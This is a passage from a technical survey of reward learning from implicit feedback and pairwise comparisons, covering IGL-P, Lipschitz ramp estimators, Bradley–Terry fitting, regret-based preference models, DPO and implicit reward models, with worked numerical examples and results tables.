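Their method, *IGL-P*, therefore has a version with three rewards: 1 for satisfied, 0 for indifferent and −1 for dissatisfied. To separate the two extremes, it needs a "definitely negative" signal that satisfied users never send and dissatisfied users send at least sometimes, such as a dislike button. If a share $\lambda$ of dissatisfied users send it, the decoded reward is

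$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } P(a \mid x,y) \le 2P(a \mid x),\\ -1/\lambda & \text{if } P(a \mid x,y) > 2P(a \mid x) \text{ and the signal is definitely negative},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The designer has to supply $\lambda$. In the simulation, unhappy users pressed dislike only 20% of the time and otherwise skipped the item, but the three-state version still learned to avoid upsetting them. Rarer dislikes slowed learning but didn't prevent it.

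With $\lambda = 0.2$, the rule counts a dissatisfied user as −5 when they press dislike and as +1 when they skip. The average is $0.2 \times (-5) + 0.8 \times 1 = -0.2$, which has the right sign but is only a fifth of the true loss. The right sign was enough in the simulation because a given user always had the same reaction to a given item. It may not be enough when reactions vary. If an item delights a user 20% of the time and annoys them the other 80%, its true average reward is −0.6, but its decoded average is $0.2 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, slightly better than an item the user ignores. Replacing $-1/\lambda$ with $1 - 2/\lambda$, here −9, would make the average for dissatisfied users exactly −1.

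### IGL-P on recommendations

Maghakian and colleagues first checked that IGL-P can learn different codes for different users. They turned a classification data set into a game with 100 users and 100 words. For half the users, 50 of the words meant "right" and the rest meant "wrong"; for the other users, the meanings were reversed. From the interactions alone, the classifier sorted both the users and the words cleanly into two groups. The codes were only partly private, because half the users shared each one. A model with little data on each user needs some sharing of this kind, but it will misinterpret feedback from anyone whose features resemble one group and whose habits match the other.

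The second test simulated readers of five American news outlets, using real Facebook posts from 2016. The two comparison systems maximised signals that Facebook had favoured. One counted emoji reactions, which Facebook had once valued at five times a like, and the other counted comments. Readers of CBS News and CNN often used emoji reactions to express displeasure, so the system that counted those reactions ended up maximising their dissatisfaction. The system that counted comments did the same to readers of ABC News, Fox News and *The New York Times*. IGL-P, which used the angry emoji as its definitely negative signal, served all five groups about equally well.

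This supports the idea that one fixed formula for all users can be unfair to some of them. It is weaker evidence that IGL-P remedies the problem, because the researchers inferred the "true" satisfaction from the outlets' aggregate reaction counts and then simulated feedback that depended only on the reader group and the satisfaction, as the method assumes.

The third test used data from a real product that recommends images to Windows users. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* identifies it as Windows Spotlight. Users could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The baseline was the product's own bandit, whose reward was a combination of signals that engineers had tuned by hand. Maghakian and colleagues report each signal as a multiple of its value under the baseline, with 95% intervals.

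| Method | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGL-P, two states | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |
| IGL-P, three states | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |

The two-state version raised dislikes by about a third and lowered likes, consistent with the simulation. The three-state version matched the baseline, with all three of its intervals including 1. The paper's discussion section states that the method "outperforms" the hand-built reward, and Microsoft Research repeats this claim. The table doesn't support it, and the two are described as "equivalent" in its own caption. Maghakian and colleagues described the same figures as "comparable" in their workshop paper. Matching the baseline is still a good result, because the engineers had tuned their reward on about ten times as much historical data.

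A separate comparison, on data from different dates, includes a bandit that maximises clicks.

| Method | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGL-P, three states | 1.010 | 1.026 | 0.918 |
| Bandit that maximises clicks | 0.979 | 0.959 | 1.311 |

According to the caption, these figures are relative to a bandit with clicks as its reward. But such a bandit has its own row in the table, and its scores would all be 1 if it were the reference. If the reference was instead the production baseline, the figures would support the stronger claim, since the intervals for likes and dislikes exclude 1. It is unclear from the paper which reference was used. In either case, if it was the same for both rows, IGL-P drew about 30% fewer dislikes and slightly more clicks than the click bandit.

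Fewer dislikes may not mean more satisfied users. In the simulation, the dislike button was the definitely negative signal. If it was here too, the method was trained to avoid the same signal that the researchers used to judge it. Maghakian and colleagues propose judging such systems by long-term outcomes whose meaning is obvious, such as whether people renew a subscription.

### Replacing the step with a ramp

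A hard threshold is fragile when the learner must estimate the posterior from data. In the five-story example, Zhang and colleagues' threshold is $0.9/1.3 = 0.69$, which is exactly the probability of the best story after good feedback, so an estimate of 0.68 changes the reward from 1 to 0. More data would shrink the estimation error, but even a tiny underestimate would have the same effect.

Their solution is a ramp, which they call a *Lipschitz* estimator, meaning that a small change in its input can cause only a proportionally small change in its output. The decoded reward is

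$$G(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & v < \theta/\alpha - \sigma,\\ \dfrac{v - (\theta/\alpha - \sigma)}{\sigma} & \theta/\alpha - \sigma \le v < \theta/\alpha,\\ 1 & v \ge \theta/\alpha,\end{cases} \qquad \sigma = \frac12\left(\frac{\theta}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{K-\alpha}\right),$$

where $v$ is the estimated probability of the displayed story. In the example, bad feedback can't raise any probability above $1/3.7 = 0.27$. The ramp occupies the upper half of the gap between 0.27 and 0.69, so it starts at 0.48. An estimate of 0.68 now gives a decoded reward of 0.94. With the exact posterior, the ramp has the same two properties as the step: it never exceeds the true reward, and it equals the true reward for the best story.

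The ramp lets them prove the first regret bound for feedback of this kind. Their simpler algorithm plays at random for $2N$ rounds, uses the first half to fit the posterior and the second half to choose a policy, and then follows that policy. The random rounds lose at most $2N$ in reward. The chosen policy loses an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ in each remaining round, or about $T/\sqrt{N}$ in total. Setting the two losses equal gives $N \approx T^{2/3}$, so the regret also grows as $T^{2/3}$. The bound also contains a factor of $\sigma^{-2/3}$, which makes it about seven times larger for the reader with rates of 0.6 and 0.3, whose ramp is about twenty times narrower than in the main example.

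A second algorithm keeps learning while it acts. After $N$ random rounds to fit the posterior, it chooses actions by *inverse-gap weighting*. An action whose estimated reward is $\Delta$ below the highest gets probability $1/(K + \gamma\Delta)$, and the action with the highest estimate gets the remaining probability. Actions with smaller gaps are therefore tried more often. With $K = 5$ and $\gamma = 100$, an action with a gap of 0.8 has a probability of about 1.2%. This algorithm's bound is also of order $T^{2/3}$, since it needs a similar initial random phase.

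Zhang and colleagues tested both on handwritten digits. The learner guessed which digit an image showed, then received a picture of the next digit up if the guess was right or the next digit down if it was wrong. A picture of a 4 therefore means "right" after an image of a 3 and "wrong" after an image of a 5. Each experiment lasted 60,000 rounds. The table gives accuracy on new images, averaged over four runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

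| Algorithm | Hard threshold | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Learns its policy from random rounds (off-policy) | 72.6% (1.5) | 75.9% (4.9) |
| Learns its policy while acting (on-policy) | 89.4% (4.0) | 90.3% (3.7) |

The spreads overlap in both rows, and four runs are too few to distinguish an advantage as small as the ramp's from chance, though the researchers describe it as clear. The advantage of learning while acting is much larger than the spreads. The experiment included no bandit with access to the true reward, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the learner lost because the reward was hidden.

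They also had to use a lower threshold than the theory gives. Each digit has one right answer, so $\theta$ and $\alpha$ are both 1 and the threshold should be 1, but they tried values between 0.33 and 0.65. A lower threshold allows for a classifier whose predicted probabilities never reach 1.

It also tolerates some accidental feedback, which neither method's derivation allows. Suppose the reader in the five-story example presses a button after 90% of the stories they like and 20% of those they don't. Then only 61% of presses during random play follow a story the reader likes, and the best story's probability after a press falls from 0.69 to 0.43. That is still above twice the prior, so Maghakian and colleagues' rule still finds the best story, although it counts some accidental presses as successes. But 0.43 is below 0.48, where the ramp starts, so the ramp would decode every round as zero.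 When using the ramp on clicks, it is therefore worth checking how high the estimated probabilities go before choosing $\theta/\alpha$.

### Written reactions to chatbot answers

Feedback can also be text. Zhang and colleagues took 20,000 questions people had asked chatbots and gave each one five candidate answers, a good one from a language model with 32 billion parameters and four bad ones from a model with half a billion. The larger model also simulated the user. It was given the question, the answer and an instruction to be satisfied or dissatisfied, and it wrote the user's next message. The learner chose an answer and received only this message as feedback.

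For the first 10,000 questions, the learner chose at random. The researchers used these rounds to train another language model to judge whether a reaction fits a given answer, which is a yes-or-no form of inverse kinematics. For the remaining 10,000, the learner used the decoded rewards to improve its choices. The average true reward rose during training, and the decoded reward stayed below it, as the theory predicts. The researchers reported these results only as learning curves.

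The simulated user's instructions create a risk for the method, because the user model sees the answer and can mention details of it in its reaction. The feedback then depends on the action as well as the reward. For example, if an answer gives code in the wrong programming language, the user might complain about that language by name. The learner can then identify the answer from the complaint almost with certainty, so the answer's probability rises far above the threshold and the learner decodes the complaint as a success. The learning curves suggest that this didn't happen often enough to spoil the result. Real users often quote and correct chatbots, so a designer would need to check for this error, for example by reading a sample of the reactions with the highest decoded rewards.

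The test was also easy in two respects. The good and bad answers came from models of very different ability. All the simulated users expressed themselves in ordinary English, so a language model could have read their satisfaction without any interaction.

### When the reaction comes at the end

A chatbot often takes several steps before the user reacts. It may ask what kind of restaurant the user wants, search for one and then book a table, and the user's thanks or complaint refers to the booking. Zhang and colleagues designed their 2026 extension for such tasks. They assume the reward arises only at the last step and that the feedback depends on the context, the final state and the reward. The *state* is the system's current situation, such as the conversation so far.

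The posterior over actions now has to be fitted separately for each final state, and random play may hardly ever reach some of them. The algorithm therefore works in stages:

1. For each final state, it learns a *homing policy* whose only aim is to get there. This needs no feedback from the user, because the system can see which state it has reached.
2. It discards the states that even their own homing policies seldom reach. Ignoring them costs little, since no policy could reach them often.
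3. It travels to each remaining state many times, takes a random last action there and fits the posterior from the reactions.
4. It learns a policy for the whole task from the decoded rewards.

The posterior also lets the learner recognise the states, mentioned earlier, in which all actions have the same expected reward. In these states, which the researchers call *homogeneous*, the posterior is $1/K$ for every action, whatever the feedback. The designer still has to supply the value of these states, $c$, because the posterior is the same whether all the actions are good or all are bad. For a chatbot that can only answer "I don't know", the researchers suggest $c = 0$.

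In the example with five actions, the posterior after bad feedback gives the best action 0.03 instead of 0.2, so at least one probability always differs from the flat value by 0.17 or more. The extended estimator outputs $c$ when the largest difference is below half that amount, uses the ramp when it is above the full amount, and blends the two in between. The theory allows only one value of $c$ for all homogeneous states, so it doesn't cover a task in which the user is happy with any action in one state and with none in another.

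The regret bound rises from $T^{2/3}$ to $T^{3/4}$ because reaching the final states takes extra episodes. To collect $N_0$ reactions from states that it reaches in a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes, the algorithm needs about $N_0/\varepsilon$ episodes. Ignoring the rarer states adds about $T\varepsilon$ to the regret, and errors in the posterior add about $T/\sqrt{N_0}$. With $N_0 = T^{1/2}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/4}$, each of these three terms is $T^{3/4}$. Halving the average loss per episode then takes sixteen times as many episodes, compared with eight times as many in the one-step problem. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could close the gap between the two bounds.

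The synthetic test has three steps and five actions. At each of the first two steps, one action keeps the system in a good state with probability 0.9, and the others do so with probability 0.1. A bad state is permanent and earns nothing. In the good final state, one action succeeds with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, as in the example with five stories. The feedback is the reward in 70% of episodes and its opposite in the other 30%. The context shows which kind of episode it is, but the learner has to discover what the context means. Random play would reach the good final state in about 7% of episodes, so the homing policies are essential. The best possible policy earns $0.9^3 = 0.729$ on average. After 40,000 episodes of policy learning, the algorithm was earning about 0.70.

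The other test used about 3,700 requests to book restaurants or cinema tickets. The system first chose one of three clarifying questions and then one of five bookings, with one correct option each time. Its average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. A language model wrote the incorrect options and the users' answers and final reactions.

This result is weaker evidence about the full algorithm than the synthetic one is. Each dialogue is its own state, so learning a homing policy for each was impractical, and the researchers used random choices on the first 500 requests instead. Random choices were feasible because two short menus offer few ways to go wrong, but a long conversation would offer many more. The published instructions for writing the reactions specify only whether the user is satisfied and contain none of the dialogue. This prevents complaints from identifying the booking, but it also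 means every simulated user expressed satisfaction in the same way. Of the two multi-step tests, only the synthetic one required the learner to discover that the same signal can mean opposite things in different contexts.

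## Fitting a reward to comparisons

When a rater picks the better of two chatbot answers, the choice has an agreed meaning, so the learner doesn't need a decoder or a baseline policy. It still has to infer how much better one answer is than the other from how often each wins, which requires an assumption about how people make mistakes.

### From wins to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model supplies that assumption. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $a$ and $b$,

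$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This is the earlier formula $P(c) \propto e^{\beta r(c)}$ with two options and $\beta$ fixed at 1. If raters choose answer A over answer B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's reward is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ higher than B's.

Most pairs of answers appear only once in real data, so the learner fits one reward predictor $f$ to all the comparisons together. With $a^+$ for the chosen answer and $a^-$ for the rejected one, it minimises the average of

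$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(f(x,a^+) - f(x,a^-)\bigr).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It is also a contrastive objective. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, both in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that $f$ currently gives to the rater's choice. Surprising choices therefore have the most influence. At a gap of $\ln 3$, each win for A widens the gap with weight 0.25 and each win for B narrows it with weight 0.75. A wins three times as often, so these changes cancel and the fit settles there.

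### What the comparisons leave open

As with clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probability that people prefer one answer to another. The constant can differ between prompts, so a fitted reward can't show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the worst answer to another. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), these constants are all that comparisons leave undetermined about the reward when people judge by a single objective and the preference model is correct.

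Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the best-fitting reward becomes unique once the reward of one reference action is known. Suppose a designer sets the reward of "I don't know" to 0 for every prompt. If answer A beats it 90% of the time and answer B beats it 75% of the time, A's reward is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ and B's is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Rewards then have a common zero across prompts, provided that "I don't know" really is equally good for every prompt.

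The comparisons must also link the answers to one another. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that, for a fixed list of items, the graph of comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If one answer wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as that answer's reward grows, so the data put no upper limit on the reward. If raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't determine the difference in reward between a poem and a program.

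The scale is a harder problem because it depends on the assumed noise. Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a rater who perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the probability of picking an answer is exactly the logistic function of the reward gap. The data determine only the ratio of the gap to the noise, so if the errors are twice as large, the same 75% implies a gap of 2.20.

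A single scale factor for the whole data set would do little harm, since doubling every reward leaves the best answer unchanged. Noise that varies between comparisons does more harm. If raters read short answers carefully and skim long ones, their careless choices between long answers will make the fitted rewards for those answers too similar.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves how far this can go. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the rater's attention multiplied by the reward gap, plus a default lean unrelated to the reward, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. The following combinations of attention, reward gap and lean all produce a 75% preference for A.

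| Reward of A minus reward of B | Attention | Default lean towards A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| −1.00 | 1 | 2.10 |

Any set of rewards can fit the data perfectly if it is paired with the right set of defaults, so neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger network helps identify the rewards. If the designer can rule out defaults, the direction of each preference is informative again, but its size is not. Showing the two answers in random order cancels a default lean towards whichever comes first. It doesn't cancel a lean towards long answers, for which the designer would need pairs matched for length or some pairs whose better answer is already known.

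Noise is also useful, because how often raters make mistakes depends on the size of the gap in reward. If they never erred, their comparisons would reveal only the order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why the order may not be enough. A gamble has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10, and a safe option pays 0. Someone who compares outcomes ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether a win pays 9 or 11. Yet the gamble is worth taking only if a win pays 11. The two cases barely differ under Bradley–Terry noise, where the rater would mistakenly choose the safe outcome over a win about once in 8,100 comparisons if a win pays 9 and once in 60,000 if it pays 11.

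For these reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a fitted reward by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and not reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

### When the model doesn't fit

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that true rewards exist. Their main condition is a form of conditional independence: given the prompt, the rejected answer provides no information about the chosen one. Let $p_+$ be the distribution of chosen answers and $p_-$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the two are independent, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, with

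$$r(x,a) = \ln \frac{p_+(a \mid x)}{p_-(a \mid x)}.$$

Suppose A makes up 60% of the chosen answers to a prompt and 30% of the rejected ones, while B makes up 20% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones. A is then chosen over B with probability $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, and B over A with probability $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. So A is chosen in 75% of the pairs that contain both, and the formula gives a gap of $\ln 2 - \ln \tfrac{2}{3} = \ln 3$, as before.

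A designer can guarantee the independence by taking chosen answers from a strong language model and rejected ones from a weak model. The fitted reward is then the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, so it rewards anything more typical of the strong model than of the weak one, including stock phrases. This reward can fit the comparisons perfectly even if nobody values what it measures.

How pairs are chosen can also set the scale of the reward. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) studies data in which the chosen answer is the best of $N$ samples. If the rejected answer comes from a separate draw, and $F(a)$ is the share of samples that answer $a$ beats, Pukdee and colleagues' formula gives a reward of $(N-1)\ln F(a)$ plus a constant. The ranking is correct for any $N$ above 1, but an answer at the 90th percentile leads the median answer by 0.59 if $N = 2$ and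 by 4.11 if $N = 8$, although the answers and the judge are the same.

Some preferences can't be represented by any reward function. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in general the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the model and 6.6 points when they didn't. More data would shrink the first error towards zero but not the second.

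One practical warning sign of misfit is a chosen answer that someone made by editing the rejected one, because the two answers are then far from independent. The model can still fit dependent data, but the fit is no longer guaranteed. Disagreement between raters is another common cause of misfit.

A rater may also be unable to choose, for example when one driving clip is faster, the other is safer, and neither is better overall. Christiano and colleagues discarded such answers. Drago and colleagues treat them as information about a conflict between objectives and fit a separate reward for each objective. This makes fitting harder. With one objective, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the reward gap, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. Drago and colleagues prove that no sensible model with several objectives has a convex loss. Two conflicting clips still conflict when they are swapped,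 so convexity would make "can't compare" at least as likely for two identical clips as for two conflicting ones, even though people should call identical clips equal.

### How many comparisons it takes

Pukdee and colleagues trace the need for data to two quantities. The *margin* is the true reward gap between two answers, and a small error in the fit can reverse a small margin. *Connectivity*, written $\lambda$, measures whether the compared pairs constrain the reward on the answers that matter later. It is low if two candidate reward functions can nearly agree on every compared pair and still disagree on the test answers. Their bound on the share of test pairs that the fitted reward ranks correctly is

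$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \max_{k>0}\left[\Pr\bigl(\text{margin} \ge k\bigr) - \frac{D\,C_n}{k^2 \lambda}\right],$$

where $D$ is a constant and $C_n$ depends on the number of comparisons $n$ and the flexibility of the predictor. $C_n$ typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bound requires sixteen times as much data to resolve gaps half as large. This is a worst case.

In the simulations, connectivity fell when the rejected answers were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Comparing only the best answers with the worst gives clear judgments but little information about the answers in between.

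They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested all the models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chatbot requests.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low scores of the top two data sets to poor connectivity, since both focus on safety. The comparison fits the theory but tests it only weakly. It has four data points, UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data, and HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but is no more accurate. The test labels also came from another reward model, not from people.

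### Rewards collected or mistakes avoided

When people compare clips of behaviour, the learner also needs an assumption about what they are judging. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people instead compare *regret*, which here means how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would collect from situation $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results,

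$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \bigl[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\bigr].$$

Suppose a robot has to reach a charging dock five squares away. Moving one square uses 2 units of battery and waiting uses 1, so $V^*$ at a distance of $d$ squares is $-2d$. Each clip lasts two steps.

| Clip | Partial return | $V^*$ at start | $V^*$ at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves two squares towards the dock | −4 | −10 | −6 | 0 |
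| Waits twice | −2 | −10 | −10 | 2 |

Both models apply the logistic function to these numbers. The partial return model predicts that people prefer the waiting robot 88% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they prefer the moving robot just as often.

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned to play a delivery game with known payoffs. The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person made, so neither model predicted individual choices well. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal play more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did.

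In the robot example, fitting partial return to regret-based choices recovers the *optimal advantage* $A^*$ of each step instead of the battery costs. The optimal advantage is the step's regret with its sign reversed: 0 for moving towards the dock, −1 for waiting and −4 for moving away. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mistake is often harmless. The best action in every situation has an advantage of 0, so a robot that maximises the sum of these numbers still drives to the dock. Using $A^*$ as the reward is a form of potential shaping, which leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, and it can speed up learning because each step's score already reflects its long-term effects.

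The unknown constant causes the harm. Scores of 0, −1 and −4 fit comparisons between clips of equal length exactly as well as scores of 2, 1 and −2. With the second set, the robot gains a point every time it waits, so it never docks. A strongly negative constant makes any quick ending attractive, including a crash. Fitting partial return has this weakness even when people do judge by partial return. Knox and colleagues give the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step, where adding 2 to every step's reward makes reaching the goal something to avoid.

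To address this, they let clips continue past the end of the task, with the reward fixed at 0 for every later step. Comparing a robot that has docked with one that is still waiting then helps determine the constant. In their experiments, this moved the best action's score closer to 0 but did not bring it to 0, and they warn that an arbitrary bias for or against finishing often remains.

The opposite mistake would be worse in the robot example. If people preferred the waiting clip because it used less battery, a learner that assumed regret would infer that waiting was the right decision. The regret model also assumes that raters recognise good decisions, which is doubtful in tasks they don't know well.

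In chatbot training, each comparison covers one reply, so the clips are a single step long. Developers then typically choose each reply for its own score, as if later turns of the conversation didn't matter. Knox and colleagues point out that this is correct if the scores are optimal advantages, since those already account for what comes later. For the scores to be optimal advantages, raters would have to foresee how each reply affects the rest of the conversation, and the comparisons alone don't show whether they do.

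### Training the policy directly

If the learned function is an advantage, the learner can skip reinforcement learning and take the action with the highest score. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also skips the separate reward model.

The derivation starts from the usual goal of chatbot training, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage of training. The penalty for straying is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Zeng and colleagues give the policy that strikes the best balance:

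$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up over every possible answer, which isn't feasible for text. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it is exactly the kind of constant that comparisons ignore. Substituting the formula into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels it and leaves

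$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Training can now adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy's implied reward is $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. This reward has a definite value for each answer only because probabilities must sum to one. The comparisons still don't determine the constant that can be added to the rewards of all answers to the same prompt.

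The reward's scale matters in DPO because $\beta$ converts reward gaps into probabilities. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, an exact fit multiplies the policy's odds of giving A rather than B by $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. If the two answers started out equally likely, the policy would almost never give B, even though raters prefer it 25% of the time.

*Contrastive preference learning*, which Hejna and colleagues set out in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), applies the same idea to behaviour over several steps and assumes that people judge by regret. It uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the policy earns a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping its actions varied. The best policy in that setting satisfies $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$. The regret model needs only the sum of the advantages in each clip, so the loss becomes

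$$-\ln \sigma\left(\alpha \sum_{\text{chosen clip}} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\text{rejected clip}} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right).$$

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version with a reference policy, in which the advantage is $\alpha \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For one-step clips, this version has the same loss as DPO.

This method avoids the bias for or against finishing because adding a constant to every log-probability would stop the probabilities from summing to one. It also avoids recomputing the best policy each time the reward changes, a step that adds a lot of computation to other ways of fitting the regret model. The drawback is that an advantage depends on the surroundings. If someone moves the charging dock, the penalties for moving and waiting are still 2 and 1, but the old advantages lead the robot to the wrong square.

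### Why implicit reward models generalise worse

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, by scoring answers with $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an *implicit* reward model. An *explicit* one adds a small output layer that turns the language model's internal representation of an answer into a score. The two can share a starting model, training data and the Bradley–Terry loss. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each ranked the better answer first.

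| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| | Maths (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| | Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| | Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Maths (RewardMATH) | 97.1% | 97.2% |
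| | Maths (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Code (RewardBench) | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |

They argue that explicit models do better on chat because implicit models depend more on the exact words. A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. When training raises an explicit model's score for "Yes, I agree", it also raises the score of any answer with a similar internal representation, and such answers usually have a similar meaning. An implicit model can raise the score only by making those particular tokens more likely. This makes other tokens, such as "Absolutely", less likely in the same place, so an answer with the same meaning can get a lower score.

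They tested this with statements that the models had to agree with. The chosen answers were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer disagreement when the wording was new. Razin and colleagues also prove a milder result for one-token answers and frozen internal representations. An implicit model never scores above 50% on pairs of tokens not seen in training, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations are well organised.

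The DPO formula suggests that implicit models can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, which counts against the rival explanation that they are at a disadvantage because they have to learn both. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 3% and leaves a wrong one at 50%, the implied reward favours the correct answer, but the model still writes the wrong one far more often. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with a puzzle whose solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit models recognised correct routes in 99.3% of new cases, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%, but never produced a correct route themselves.

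The implicit models' wins on maths and code need a different explanation, which Razin and colleagues leave open. Their theory predicts that explicit models lose their advantage when the subject changes, but not that implicit models score 22 points higher. The implicit models were not simply better at maths, since on the same RewardBench maths problems they scored 73.7% after training on chat and 51.5% after training on maths from another source. These results come from fairly small models, and each maths and code test had only 200 examples.

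An explicit reward model is the safer default for scoring new answers when the subject stays the same and the wording varies. It also separated good answers from bad ones by a wider margin on the chat test (1.01 standard deviations against 0.81), which makes later reinforcement learning easier. If the subject will change, neither kind is reliably better, and the designer should compare both on a few hundred labelled pairs from the new subject. Rewording the answers in those pairs and scoring them again is a quick way to check whether a model's scores depend on meaning or wording.

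## Modelling hidden differences between raters and feedback types

A rater's choice between two answers may depend on who the rater is, but a Bradley–Terry fit gives each answer one reward for everybody. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 point, and the other 49% prefer B by 10 points. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 51% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for A by $\ln(51/49) = 0.04$. But giving everyone B would bring an average benefit of $0.49 \times 10 = 4.9$ points, compared with $0.51 \times 1 = 0.51$ points for A.

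More comparisons wouldn't correct this. If the second group preferred B by only half a point, A would have the higher average benefit (0.51 against 0.25), but people would make the same choices.

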